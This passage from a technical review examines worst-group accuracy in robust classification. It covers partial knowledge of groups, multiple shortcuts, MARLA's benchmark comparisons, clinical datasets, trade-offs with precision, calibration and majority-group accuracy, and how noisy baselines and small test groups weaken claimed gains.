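Four datasets have a setting with partial knowledge of the groups. On CheXpert, the known attribute is either race (White, Black or other) or gender. Combined with the class label, race gives six known groups and gender gives four, while the test covers all 12 combinations of race, gender and label. On CivilComments, the known attribute is whether a comment mentions one identity (Black, LGBTQ or Muslim), and the test covers toxic and non-toxic comments for all eight identities. On the GRACE heart registry, the known attribute is age (under 65, or 65 and over) or sex, and the test covers the four combinations of the two.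 On the intensive-care records of MIMIC-IV, the known attribute is race or gender, and the test covers ten combinations. The test groups for GRACE and MIMIC-IV are not split by outcome, and this strongly affects the results on both datasets.

### Why partial knowledge needs its own test

Like worst-class accuracy, accuracy on a known group can rise while accuracy on an unknown group inside it falls. A full-knowledge test cannot reveal this failure, because its selection score covers every tested group.

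Training on an incomplete list of groups carries a similar risk, and Gourabathina and colleagues prove a proposition about it. Let $\pi_G$ be the share of group $G$ in the population and $R_G(h)$ the average loss of model $h$ on that group. ERM minimizes $\sum_G\pi_G R_G(h)$. If Group DRO omits group $G_i$, it minimizes

$$\max_{G\neq G_i}R_G(h).$$

The proposition is that, for at least one choice of $G_i$, either ERM already minimizes this incomplete objective or some model that minimizes it has a higher loss than ERM on $G_i$.

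The proof starts from the fact that ERM minimizes average loss. A model that matched ERM on every group and beat it on at least one would have a lower average loss, which is impossible. Any model whose group losses differ from ERM's must therefore be worse than ERM on some group.

Suppose first that Group DRO with the complete list has a solution $h^+$ whose group losses differ from ERM's, and let $V$ be its worst-group loss. Now suppose the list omits a group on which $h^+$ is worse than ERM. The lowest achievable worst-group loss on the shorter list is at most $V$. If it equals $V$, $h^+$ also solves the incomplete problem, and it is worse than ERM on the omitted group. If it is below $V$, any solution of the incomplete problem has a loss below $V$ on every remaining group. Its loss on the omitted group must then be at least $V$, since no classifier has a loss below $V$ on every group in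 the complete list. The loss of $h^+$ on the omitted group is at most $V$ and higher than ERM's, so the new solution is also worse than ERM there.

Now suppose that every solution for the complete list has the same group losses as ERM, and that we omit the group on which ERM has its lowest loss. If ERM is still optimal for the remaining groups, the first alternative holds. Otherwise, some model has a lower worst-group loss than ERM on the remaining groups. That model must have a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group, because otherwise it would have a lower worst-group loss than ERM over the complete list or, if ERM's group losses are all equal, a lower average loss.

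The following example shows how an omission can do harm.

| Group | Share | Loss of ERM | Loss of an alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, known | 80% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B, known | 10% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| C, omitted | 10% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If these are the only two models available, ERM selects the first because its average loss is lower (0.10 against 0.145). Group DRO on A and B selects the second, which raises the loss on C from 0.20 to 0.50. Group DRO on all three groups would select the first.

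The proposition shows much less than this example. Applied to the same numbers, the proof omits A instead of C. ERM is still optimal for B and C, so the proposition holds without any harm. When there is harm, it may affect a large majority group that remains the most accurate, and Group DRO might have caused the same harm with the complete list. The proposition therefore does not imply that WGA falls, that every omitted group is harmed, or that the harm is large. It also concerns exact minimization over the whole population, not a network trained on a finite sample. It gives no reason to prefer MARLA either, since any model whose group losses differ from ERM's is worse than ERM on at least one group.

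A simulation by Gourabathina and colleagues shows that the harm can be large. They gave one unknown group a shortcut that misled in the known groups, and gave the known groups a shortcut that misled in the unknown one. With one known group five times the size of the unknown group, ERM was 84.9% accurate on the unknown group and Group DRO was 49.1% accurate. Group DRO did worse than ERM in all 12 configurations, by 6 to 40 points. However, this version of Group DRO gave the unknown group's examples no weight. In practice, an example from an unknown group usually also belongs to a known one and keeps some weight. MARLA beat ERM in ten configurations but lost in two, both with the smallest unknown group.

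### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Unknown groups are a particular problem when the data contain several shortcuts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, the composite images of urban and country cars. The background and a second object each match the label in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so neither matches it in only 0.25% of the images.

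They report how far accuracy falls when one or both shortcuts mislead. The table converts these drops into accuracies.

| Method | Shortcuts labelled in training | Average, training proportions | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
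| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

With background labels alone, Group DRO became more accurate on images with a misleading background but lost 17 points on those with a misleading object. Balancing the backgrounds removes one useful cue, but the object still matches the label in 95% of each group, so it becomes relatively more useful to rely on. WGA doesn't show this loss because the worst groups are those where both shortcuts mislead, and accuracy there rose by 11 points.

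Inferring the groups did not solve the problem. When EIIL used a reference network trained for one epoch, accuracy rose to 91.3% on images where only the background was misleading but fell to 70.8% where only the object was. With a reference network trained for two epochs, the figures were 74.0% and 88.7%. The results differed because ERM learned the shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were between 71% and 72%. JTT showed the same reversal in accuracy.

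Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each way of altering the images, such as swapping backgrounds or objects between classes. Another classifier predicts which alteration an image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. Its accuracy was at least 90.8% in every column of the table above. The method needs no shortcut labels, but its user must know what kinds of shortcut to alter.

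Correcting for an attribute can fail to close an accuracy gap between its groups when something else causes the gap. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that was less accurate for one sex. Resampling by sex did not close the gap. Later work found that the classifier used chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts, and that these were not equally common in men and women. Balancing the test data by these artefacts made accuracy equal for both sexes.

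They recreated this situation in four image and text datasets. A second attribute, standing in for sex, divided the data into two halves, and a shortcut matched the label in 95% of the examples in one half and 80% in the other. Grouping by the second attribute performed worse overall than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. The next table gives the lower of the accuracies for the attribute's two values, averaged over Group DRO and resampling.

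| Groups used in training | Lower accuracy across the second attribute |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Second attribute and class | 69.9% |
| Shortcut and class | 77.9% |
| Shortcut, second attribute and class | 79.2% |

The small drops below ERM are within the variation between runs, but the gains of seven points or more are not. In these data, the four combinations of class and second attribute are already equally common, so balancing them changes nothing and the shortcut stays as predictive. JTT also depended on the choice of groups, because Alloula and colleagues used those groups to select its models.

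*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* reports an earlier test of partial knowledge that supports the same conclusion. Each image has a small photograph above a red or green digit or piece of clothing. Whether the lower picture shows a digit or clothing is the known shortcut, and its colour is the unknown one. When colour matched the label in 95% of the examples, DFR's WGA was about 35 points lower with labels for only the known shortcut than with labels for both. EVaLS, which used neither set of labels, did better than a version that used labels for the known shortcut for model selection.

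*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) reports that suppressing several shortcuts together raises worst-group accuracy by up to 8%, but its method uses group annotations in training.

### MARLA's comparison

Gourabathina and colleagues compared MARLA with 24 baselines on seven datasets, averaging results over three runs. No single table includes every baseline. With no knowledge of the groups, MARLA had the highest WGA on five datasets. It trailed Diverse Prototypical Ensembles by 0.9 points on Waterbirds, and on CheXpert it trailed DFR by 0.5 points and GSR, which used annotated validation data, by 0.9.

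With partial knowledge of the groups, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA) in six of nine comparisons. The table covers the two datasets where its WGA was not always the highest.

| Method | CheXpert, race known | CheXpert, gender known | CivilComments, Black known | CivilComments, LGBTQ known | CivilComments, Muslim known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 41.7% | 41.7% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
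| AFR | 63.9% | 63.9% | 38.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% |
| DFR | 63.9% | 63.4% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 70.0% | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| IRM | 71.4% | 71.3% | 67.0% | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| Evidential Alignment | 75.8% | 75.6% | 62.1% | 63.7% | 59.4% |
| MARLA | 73.4% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% |

MARLA scored more than two points below Evidential Alignment in both CheXpert settings. On CivilComments, MARLA's two leads are small compared with the standard deviations, which are about two points for MARLA and up to 4.5 for the other methods. MARLA was tuned over ten configurations and JTT over 25, while Group DRO, whose results depend heavily on regularization, had only one in this setting.

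Knowing one attribute did not help MARLA on either dataset. On CheXpert, its worst-group accuracy was 75.3% with no knowledge of the groups and 75.2% with full knowledge, about two points above both results with partial knowledge. On CivilComments, it was 71.6% with no knowledge and 72.9% with full knowledge, but only 65% to 67% with partial knowledge. An incomplete list of groups may therefore be a worse guide than worst-class accuracy. However, the partial-knowledge runs on CivilComments searched different hyperparameters, so the drop does not measure the effect of group knowledge alone.

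MARLA's advantage is smaller when the groups are fully known. It scored below other methods that also did not train on group labels, with 85.0% on CelebA against 88.8% for Correct-n-Contrast, and 69.6% on MultiNLI against 73.4% for AFR. Gourabathina and colleagues accept that methods that use group labels can be preferable when the complete list of groups is known.

### The clinical results

GRACE seems to show most clearly how much AFR depends on group labels.

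| Method | No knowledge | Age known | Sex known | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.3% | 91.1% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| AFR | 52.7% | 84.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 91.3% | 39.7% | 45.1% | 87.5% |
| MARLA | 94.2% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Age labels raised AFR's worst-group accuracy by 31 points, but AFR stayed below ERM in every setting. MARLA beat ERM by less than two points in every setting, and its standard deviation was 3.7 points when age was known.

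Model selection cannot explain the results for Learning from Failure. The model chosen with no knowledge of the groups had at least 91.3% accuracy in all four combinations of age and sex, and therefore on each sex. The model chosen with sex known had an average accuracy of 71.8%, so its accuracy was at most 71.8% on at least one sex. Selection based on accuracy for men and women is very unlikely to have favored the second model over the first. The partial-knowledge setting must therefore have used different candidate models, or groups defined by the outcome as well as sex. CVaR and several other baselines show the same pattern.

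A larger problem is that these scores are a poor measure of how well a model predicts deaths. Only 3.9% of the GRACE test patients died in hospital, so a rule that always predicts survival is 96.1% accurate. The groups combine age and sex but not outcome, so they don't separate patients who died from those who survived. The MARLA paper's appendix gives further results for models chosen without knowledge of the groups.

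| Method | Deaths detected | Survivors classified correctly | WGA by age and sex | WGA by age, sex and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.3% | 99.9% | 92.5% | 1.3% |
| AFR | 33.0% | 68.1% | 61.0% | 19.9% |
| Class resampling | 68.9% | 81.3% | 71.8% | 62.4% |
| MARLA | 78.1% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 72.2% |

ERM's high WGA comes from predicting survival for almost everyone. AFR detected more deaths but raised many more false alarms, and its average accuracy over the two classes was about 50%, similar to ERM's. Class resampling had a lower WGA over age and sex than ERM but was far better at the actual task.

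The appendix results favor MARLA more strongly than the main comparison does, but the high detection rate in the appendix and the high WGA in the main table come from different models. MARLA's WGA by age and sex is 81.6% in the appendix and 94.2% in the main table. Its detection rates in the appendix imply an average accuracy of about 91%, compared with 95.8% in the main table.

MIMIC-IV has a similar problem. If the outcome is readmission within 30 days, which applies to 20.0% of the test patients, always predicting "no" would be 80.0% accurate, the same as ERM's average accuracy. MARLA's WGA was between 78.2% and 79.1% in all settings, compared with 73.0% to 75.3% for AFR and 72.1% for ERM. But when Gourabathina and colleagues replaced MARLA's correction directions with random ones, WGA was still 77.0%, so most of the gain over ERM did not depend on finding the directions associated with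 errors.

### Rows from different experiments

ERM's results on CivilComments differ between the tables. Its WGA is 63.2% and its average accuracy 85.4% under no and full knowledge, but 48.0% and 92.3% under partial knowledge. The first two figures match those of Yang and colleagues, whose version of the dataset has 148,304 training and 71,854 test comments. The MARLA appendix lists WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, as the source of its data, but gives no comment counts to confirm that the versions match.

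The average accuracies suggest that they do not. MARLA's average is between 89.5% and 91.4% in every setting, while none of the no-knowledge rows that match Yang and colleagues' results exceeds 85.4%. A correction for rare groups would not normally raise average accuracy by six points. The experiment with random directions is a fairer comparison because it kept the same data and procedure. On CivilComments, random directions gave a WGA of 60.1% and an average of 92.5%, so MARLA's WGA of 71.6% is still 11.5 points higher. On Waterbirds, the gain in WGA was 25.4 points.

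The full-knowledge tables also mix sources. The figures for JTT, AFR, DFR and Group DRO on most of the standard benchmarks come from the papers that introduced or tested those methods. If a method's figures change between settings, the change can therefore reflect different code or tuning as well as different group knowledge.

Some entries also appear to be in the wrong columns. The table gives Group DRO a WGA of 77.7% on CivilComments and 69.9% on MultiNLI, but *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* lists these numbers the other way round. Sagawa and colleagues also originally reported 77.7% for MultiNLI. For Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, the WGA on three datasets is higher than the average accuracy. This is impossible when the groups cover all the data, so the two columns are probably swapped.

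### A checklist for reporting annotation use

A paper that reports worst-group results should give enough detail for readers to check the following points:

1. Which attributes have labels in the training, validation and retraining data, and for how many examples.
2. Whether those labels enter the loss, fit part of the network, choose hyperparameters or choose the stopping point.
3. The exact selection score, and whether every setting selects from the same trained models.
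4. The full lists of known and tested groups, and whether each list includes the class label.
5. The size of each group in the validation set, and whether someone balanced that set using group information.
6. The accuracy of every tested group, including groups where only one of several shortcuts misleads.
7. The WGA of a rule that always predicts the most common class, with accuracy on each class alongside it.
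8. The number of configurations tried for each method, including ERM.
9. The origin of each row, with the dataset version and the size of each split.
10. For partial knowledge, the results with each attribute hidden in turn.

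## What is lost when worst-group accuracy rises

Methods that raise WGA change a network's predictions for every group, and some of those changes are for the worse.

### Average accuracy

Papers report average accuracy on Waterbirds in two ways, weighting each group by its share of the test set or of the training set. The two averages can move in opposite directions, as they did when Kumar retrained a network on groups inferred with a blur test.

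| Group | ERM | Retrained | Change | Share of test set | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.7% | 97.8% | −1.9 | 38.9% | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 77.8% | 81.0% | +3.2 | 38.9% | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.3% | 80.8% | +23.5 | 11.1% | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.6% | 93.5% | −0.1 | 11.1% | 22.0% |
| Average, test shares | 85.8% | 88.9% | +3.1 | | |
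| Average, training shares | 97.0% | 96.0% | −1.0 | | |

The change in an average is the sum of the group changes, each multiplied by the group's share. With the training shares, this is

$$0.730(-1.9)+0.038(3.2)+0.012(23.5)+0.220(-0.1)\approx-1.0.$$

The large gain on waterbirds on land adds less than 0.3 points to average accuracy because the group is small. On 1,000 images with the training set's group proportions, the retrained network makes about 40 errors, 10 more than ERM. With the test set's proportions, it makes 111 errors, 31 fewer than ERM.

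Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on the population the classifier is used on. Suppose the background is misleading equally often for both kinds of bird, and waterbirds are as common as in the training set. The two networks have the same average accuracy when the background is misleading in about 16% of images. Below 16%, ERM has the higher average. This figure is only approximate because Kumar used one random seed.

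Some tables mix the two averages. Pezeshki and colleagues list averages of both 97.3% and 83.5% for ERM on Waterbirds. The first is in a row taken from an earlier paper, which used the training weights, and the second is in a row without group labels. XRM's average of 89.3% therefore looks like a loss of 8 points or a gain of almost 6, depending on the row used for comparison.

On CelebA, the test set has about the same group proportions as the training set, so lower average accuracy means more errors on data with similar proportions. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, EVaLS raised worst-group accuracy from 47.4% to 85.3% but lowered average accuracy from 95.5% to 89.4%. Blond men make up 0.9% of the test set, so for every 1,000 people, EVaLS made about three fewer errors on blond men and at least 64 more on everyone else.

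Other methods lose less average accuracy. Gourabathina and colleagues report average accuracy of 95.2% for MARLA on CelebA, close to ERM's, with a WGA of 82.8%. On MultiNLI, however, XRM raised WGA by 4.2 points compared with ERM but lowered average accuracy by more, 6.3 points.

### Precision

All members of a group belong to the same class, so accuracy on a group is a form of recall. It is the proportion of examples with class $y$ and attribute $a$ that the classifier labels correctly, $P(\hat y=y\mid y,a)$. Precision is the proportion of examples predicted as class $y$ that belong to it, $P(y\mid\hat y=y)$. A classifier can raise recall on a small group by predicting that group's class more often, which may lower precision.

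In the following made-up example, two classifiers screen 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill older patients detected, out of 80 | 72 (90%) | 72 (90%) |
| Ill younger patients detected, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 17 (85%) |
| False alarms, out of 720 healthy older patients | 36 (5%) | 108 (15%) |
| False alarms, out of 180 healthy younger patients | 9 (5%) | 27 (15%) |
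| WGA | 50% | 85% |
| Precision for "ill" | 82/127 = 65% | 89/224 = 40% |

Classifier B detects seven more ill patients but raises 90 more false alarms. Accuracy on both healthy groups falls from 95% to 85%, but this does not limit WGA because accuracy on the worst group has only risen to 85%.

Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between WGA and worst-case precision, the lowest precision on any class, on representative datasets from their benchmark. The table gives some of their results with group labels available, including the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. They selected these models by WGA on the test set, so the WGA figures are somewhat optimistic.

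| Dataset | Method | WGA | Worst-case precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 8.0% |
| CelebA | DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% | 8.9% |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7% | 57.8% | 8.1% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 70.6% | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| CivilComments | DFR | 69.6% | 52.3% | 16.6% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9% |
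| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% | 9.1% |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 7.1% |

MMD, which is designed to give different groups similar features, had the highest precision on CelebA, at 90.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 24.4%. A network that rarely predicts "blond" is usually right when it does, but it misses many blond people.

On Waterbirds, WGA and precision rose together, although Yang and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental. Much of this is due to the mix of groups in the test set. Kumar's accuracies imply that precision for "waterbird" rose from 66% to 70% on the test set, where landbirds on water are common and cause most of the false alarms. With the training proportions, precision for the same two networks would fall from 95% to 90%, because landbirds on land would make up a larger share of the images and the second network misclassifies more of them.

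In medical screening, low precision means more healthy people are sent for further tests. On the GRACE heart registry, the detection rates given above imply that for every 1,000 patients, MARLA would flag about 30 deaths and raise 84 false alarms, a precision of 27%. Class resampling would flag 27 deaths and raise 180 false alarms, a precision of 13%. Whether either precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a patient after an alarm, which WGA does not measure.

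### Calibration

Class balancing can harm a classifier's calibration, because the rare class is more common in the balanced data than in the population. If two classes have equal weight in training, and the rare one has a true share $\pi$, an ideal classifier's probability $\tilde p$ is related to the true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On CelebA, this multiplies the odds of "blond" by 5.7, so a true probability of 30% becomes 71%.

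Researchers have measured the effect mostly in clinical prediction. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-examines imbalance correction on published clinical tasks, describes simulations of logistic regression by van den Goorbergh and colleagues. Oversampling the rare class, undersampling the common one and SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of the rare class, all made the models strongly overestimate risk. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of that technique, reports that these corrections did not raise AUC and improved the balance between detected cases and false alarms only as much as moving the decision threshold did. The review also cites later simulations with machine-learning algorithms, in which uncorrected models were at least as well calibrated as corrected ones in every scenario, and recalibration could not always fix the corrected models.

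*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, gives an example of successful recalibration. After oversampling, the model predicted about 18 times as many aneurysms as occurred (an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.054). Adjusting the model's intercept, a single number added to every logit, brought the ratio to 1.00, though the model still overestimated the highest risks.

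A correction based only on class proportions, such as inverting the formula above, is exact if balancing leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. Random undersampling meets this condition, but SMOTE adds artificial examples that change the distribution within the rare class. In tests on tree-based models, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that SMOTE's calibration error was 0.090 without this correction and 0.096 with it. Isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve from predicted to observed probabilities on held-out data, repaired the calibration.

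Balancing groups should cause the same difficulty as SMOTE. For example, it changes the mix of backgrounds within each class of birds, so correcting for class proportions cannot fully undo that change.

Yang and colleagues found that the effect on calibration in deep networks depends on the dataset. Group DRO and DFR more than doubled calibration error on CelebA but reduced it on Waterbirds, where ERM is overconfident about images with misleading backgrounds. CVaR had the largest calibration error on MultiNLI, at 41.4% compared with 8.1% for ERM.

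Calibration on average can also hide a failure on one group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied prediction sets, which contain every label whose score passes a threshold. They set the threshold on calibration data so that 90% of the sets would contain the correct label. For an ordinary model on Waterbirds, the sets contained it for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Because that group made up only 2.5% of the calibration data, the total can still reach 90% if the sets contain the correct label for 91% of the other images.

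Octadion and colleagues compared five training methods on Waterbirds and CelebA with four pretrained networks. Worst-group coverage differed between methods by up to 36 points with one shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with a separate threshold for each group. Fitting separate thresholds requires knowing or predicting the groups in the calibration data, but not retraining the network.

Separate thresholds do not make the network more accurate. With two classes, a prediction set can reach its coverage target by listing both labels, which gives the user no information. Better training still helped, since with separate thresholds the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM in five of the six settings where a comparison was possible.

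### Lower accuracy for the majority

The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups can narrow because the worst group improves or because the best group declines. In Kumar's experiment, it shrank from 42.4 to 17.0 points. Of that 25.4-point reduction, 23.5 points came from improvement in the worst group and 1.9 from lower accuracy on landbirds on land.

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. The levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in 1995, holds that reducing inequality in this way is not an improvement. *Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that Mittelstadt and colleagues found that levelling down often happens when methods enforce fairness between groups.

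*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines the system Meta used after a legal settlement set targets for reducing differences in ad delivery between groups. Meta could meet those targets by showing the ads to fewer people. The system reduced the measured differences, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as jobs.

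WGA is less vulnerable to the objection than a measure of equality, because making other groups worse never raises the minimum. As *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) puts it, minimizing the worst group's loss should harm other groups only when necessary. But WGA does not penalize unnecessary harm either. Four groups with accuracies of 95%, 95%, 95% and 85% have the same WGA as four groups with 86%, 86%, 86% and 85%. Choosing the model with the higher average when WGA is tied would avoid the second outcome. (Accuracy can also fall on groups missing from the list, which WGA over the known groups does not detect.)

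One reply to the objection, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests, is to require equal benefits only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. Kumar's retrained network would fail this condition if it were applied strictly to accuracy. So would the version that used the true groups, which lost 2.9 and 1.7 points on the two majority groups. One possible defense of these networks is that part of the original accuracy on the majority groups came from the background and would disappear wherever the backgrounds changed. Whether that justifies the loss depends on how likely such a change is.

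Another reply is to set a minimum for every group instead of asking for equality. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) writes one version of this as

$$P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,a)>t\quad\text{for every } a,$$

where $t$ might be an 80% detection rate. A group above the minimum does not have to get worse because another group is below it. The minimum says nothing about false alarms, however, so a classifier could satisfy it by flagging everyone.

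Improving detection for the worse-off group can increase false positives, as in bowel cancer screening. England's programme tests stool samples for blood and usually refers people above 120 micrograms per gram for a colonoscopy. Women tend to have less blood in their samples, so a shared threshold detects a smaller proportion of their cancers. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) compares this with Sweden, where the thresholds are 40 for women and 80 for men. Detection there is more equal, but more colonoscopies find nothing.

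Raising the threshold for men could also equalize detection and would require fewer colonoscopies, but it would miss more cancers in men. Abdulrahman and Trengove reject this as unethical. They recommend lower thresholds for an underdiagnosed group when the follow-up procedure carries little risk and a person reviews each referral. If the number of colonoscopies is fixed, though, offering more to women leaves fewer for men.

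Depending on why a group's performance is poor, it can sometimes be improved without this trade-off. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* recommends finding the cause first. If the labels are poor, the remedy is better labels, and if the model is too simple for one group's data, the remedy is a more flexible model. If the relation between inputs and disease differs between groups, additional features or separate models may help.

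### Compute and tuning

Methods for inferring groups differ greatly in running time. Pezeshki and colleagues report that one run of Learning to Split, an earlier method, took 20 hours on Waterbirds, while XRM took 10 minutes on the same graphics processor. Despite the longer run, WGA with Learning to Split was 86.1%, two points lower than with XRM followed by Group DRO.

Tuning multiplies these running times. The search procedure of Yang and colleagues takes 19 runs for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds, those runs would take nearly 16 days with Learning to Split and just over three hours with XRM, not counting XRM's second stage.

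Running time also depends on how quickly training converges. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs and sometimes more than a thousand, while ERM usually converged well before 300. DFR needed only a few epochs on top of an ERM network, although Group DRO generally achieved the larger improvement.

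Last-layer methods also take little compute to tune, because many configurations can share one feature extractor, whereas methods such as Kumar's train a second full network.

### When to keep ERM

ERM is the natural choice when the classifier will serve a population like its training data and errors are equally harmful in every group. Average accuracy is then the right objective, and a higher WGA does not justify a lower average. ERM is also a strong choice when users need reliable probabilities, since they can move the decision threshold to detect more cases without changing the probabilities.

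Another reason to keep ERM is that the easily learned feature may be the core feature, as in the coloured-digit experiments where XRM did worse than ERM.

If annotated validation data are available, tuning ERM may be enough. When Pezeshki and colleagues used human group labels to choose ERM's settings, its WGA on CivilComments rose from 67.2% to 74.0%, while Group DRO trained on those labels reached 73.8%. On MultiNLI, ERM reached 72.0% and Group DRO 73.4%. Tuning barely helped on CelebA, where ERM reached 55.1% and Group DRO 88.3%, so closing a gap that large requires a different training method.

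## Telling a real gain from noise or a weak benchmark

With ordinary training (ERM) on Waterbirds, Kumar obtained a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 57.3%, Pezeshki and colleagues 66.4%, Yang and colleagues 69.1%, and Liu and colleagues 72.6%. These baselines span 15 points, more than many claimed gains. A new method with a WGA of 75% would beat the lowest by almost 18 points but the highest by little more than two.

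### Why the same baseline gets different scores

Tuning and the choice of when to stop training can greatly change the baseline's worst-group accuracy. Kumar trained to convergence with one seed. The wide search by Idrissi and colleagues described above raised ERM to 85.5%, whereas a very strong penalty lowered it to 21.3% for Sagawa and colleagues.

The pretrained network matters as much. In Yang and colleagues' tests of ViT-B, changing only the pretraining data moved ERM's score between 26.5% and 82.7%. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 89.0% for its method with ResNet-50 and 93.6% with the much larger ViT-H-14, a difference due to the network rather than the method. Randomly altering the training images may also help. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) lists 63.7% for ERM without such augmentation and 80.7% with it.

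Papers also differ in which version of Waterbirds they use. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) uses a regenerated copy that may differ slightly from the original because of random seeds. *MaskTune* (2022) introduces a corrected version, because some backgrounds already contained other birds and some landbirds were labeled "waterbird". ERM reached 80.8% on the corrected images, compared with an earlier result of 60% on the original ones. The two figures come from different training runs, so the corrections may explain only part of the gap. The MaskTune method's 86.4%, quoted above, also comes from the corrected images. Its gain over ERM is therefore 5.6 points, rather than the 26 points obtained by comparing it with the earlier ERM result, and the 86.4% is not comparable with other results on the original dataset.

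Waterbirds has enough labelling errors to affect the best scores. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) lists 36 of its species as seabirds, but three of these (Western Meadowlark, Western Wood Pewee and Eastern Towhee) are songbirds. The same three are still labelled "water" in the species table of *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026). With about 60 photographs per species, they make up roughly 7% of the waterbird images. A network that correctly classified them as landbirds could score only about 93% on waterbirds. But the errors are the same in the training and test sets, so a network can learn them.

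A fair comparison requires rerunning ERM with the same data, pretrained weights, augmentation, selection score and number of configurations as the new method. Kumar changed only the sampling weights, so the rise from 57.3% to 80.8% is a fair estimate of what the inferred groups added in that set-up. It does not show that the method beats a well-tuned ERM model, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with ERM.

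The number of configurations tried matters because every method is sensitive to its settings. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models on five image datasets. Within the recommended ranges, the worst settings reached at most 30% of the WGA of the best. On UrbanCars, trying 16 random combinations for each method improved on the results of Li and colleagues by 23% on average and up to 37%. Part of the difficulty Li and colleagues found with multiple shortcuts therefore came from tuning.

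### How precise a group accuracy is

A test set is a sample, so the accuracy measured on it differs somewhat from the accuracy on all similar images. For a measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ test images, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For an accuracy of 86% on 642 waterbirds on land, the interval is ±2.7 percentage points. The table uses the group sizes in *Mind the GAP* (2024).

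| Group | Images | Interval at 60% accuracy | Interval at 86% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water, test set | 2,255 | ±2.0 points | ±1.4 points |
| Waterbirds on land, test set | 642 | ±3.8 points | ±2.7 points |
| Blond men in CelebA, test set | 180 | ±7.2 points | ±5.1 points |
| Waterbirds on land, validation set | 133 | ±8.3 points | ±5.9 points |

The formula fails for very small groups and for accuracies near 100%. If a network classifies all 14 images in a group correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 78% to 100% for the same group.

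A published lead can amount to a few test images. In the setting without group labels, Gourabathina and colleagues list worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 82.8% ± 0.5 for MARLA and 81.9% ± 0.2 for Diverse Prototypical Ensembles. The small standard deviations describe variation between training runs, so they don't show that the lead is secure. If blond men are the worst group for both methods, the lead of 0.9 points is less than two images out of 180.

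Two classifiers tested on the same images can be compared more precisely, because an image that both get right or both get wrong says nothing about which is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the new classifier gets right and $c$ the number that only the old one gets right. The gain and its interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

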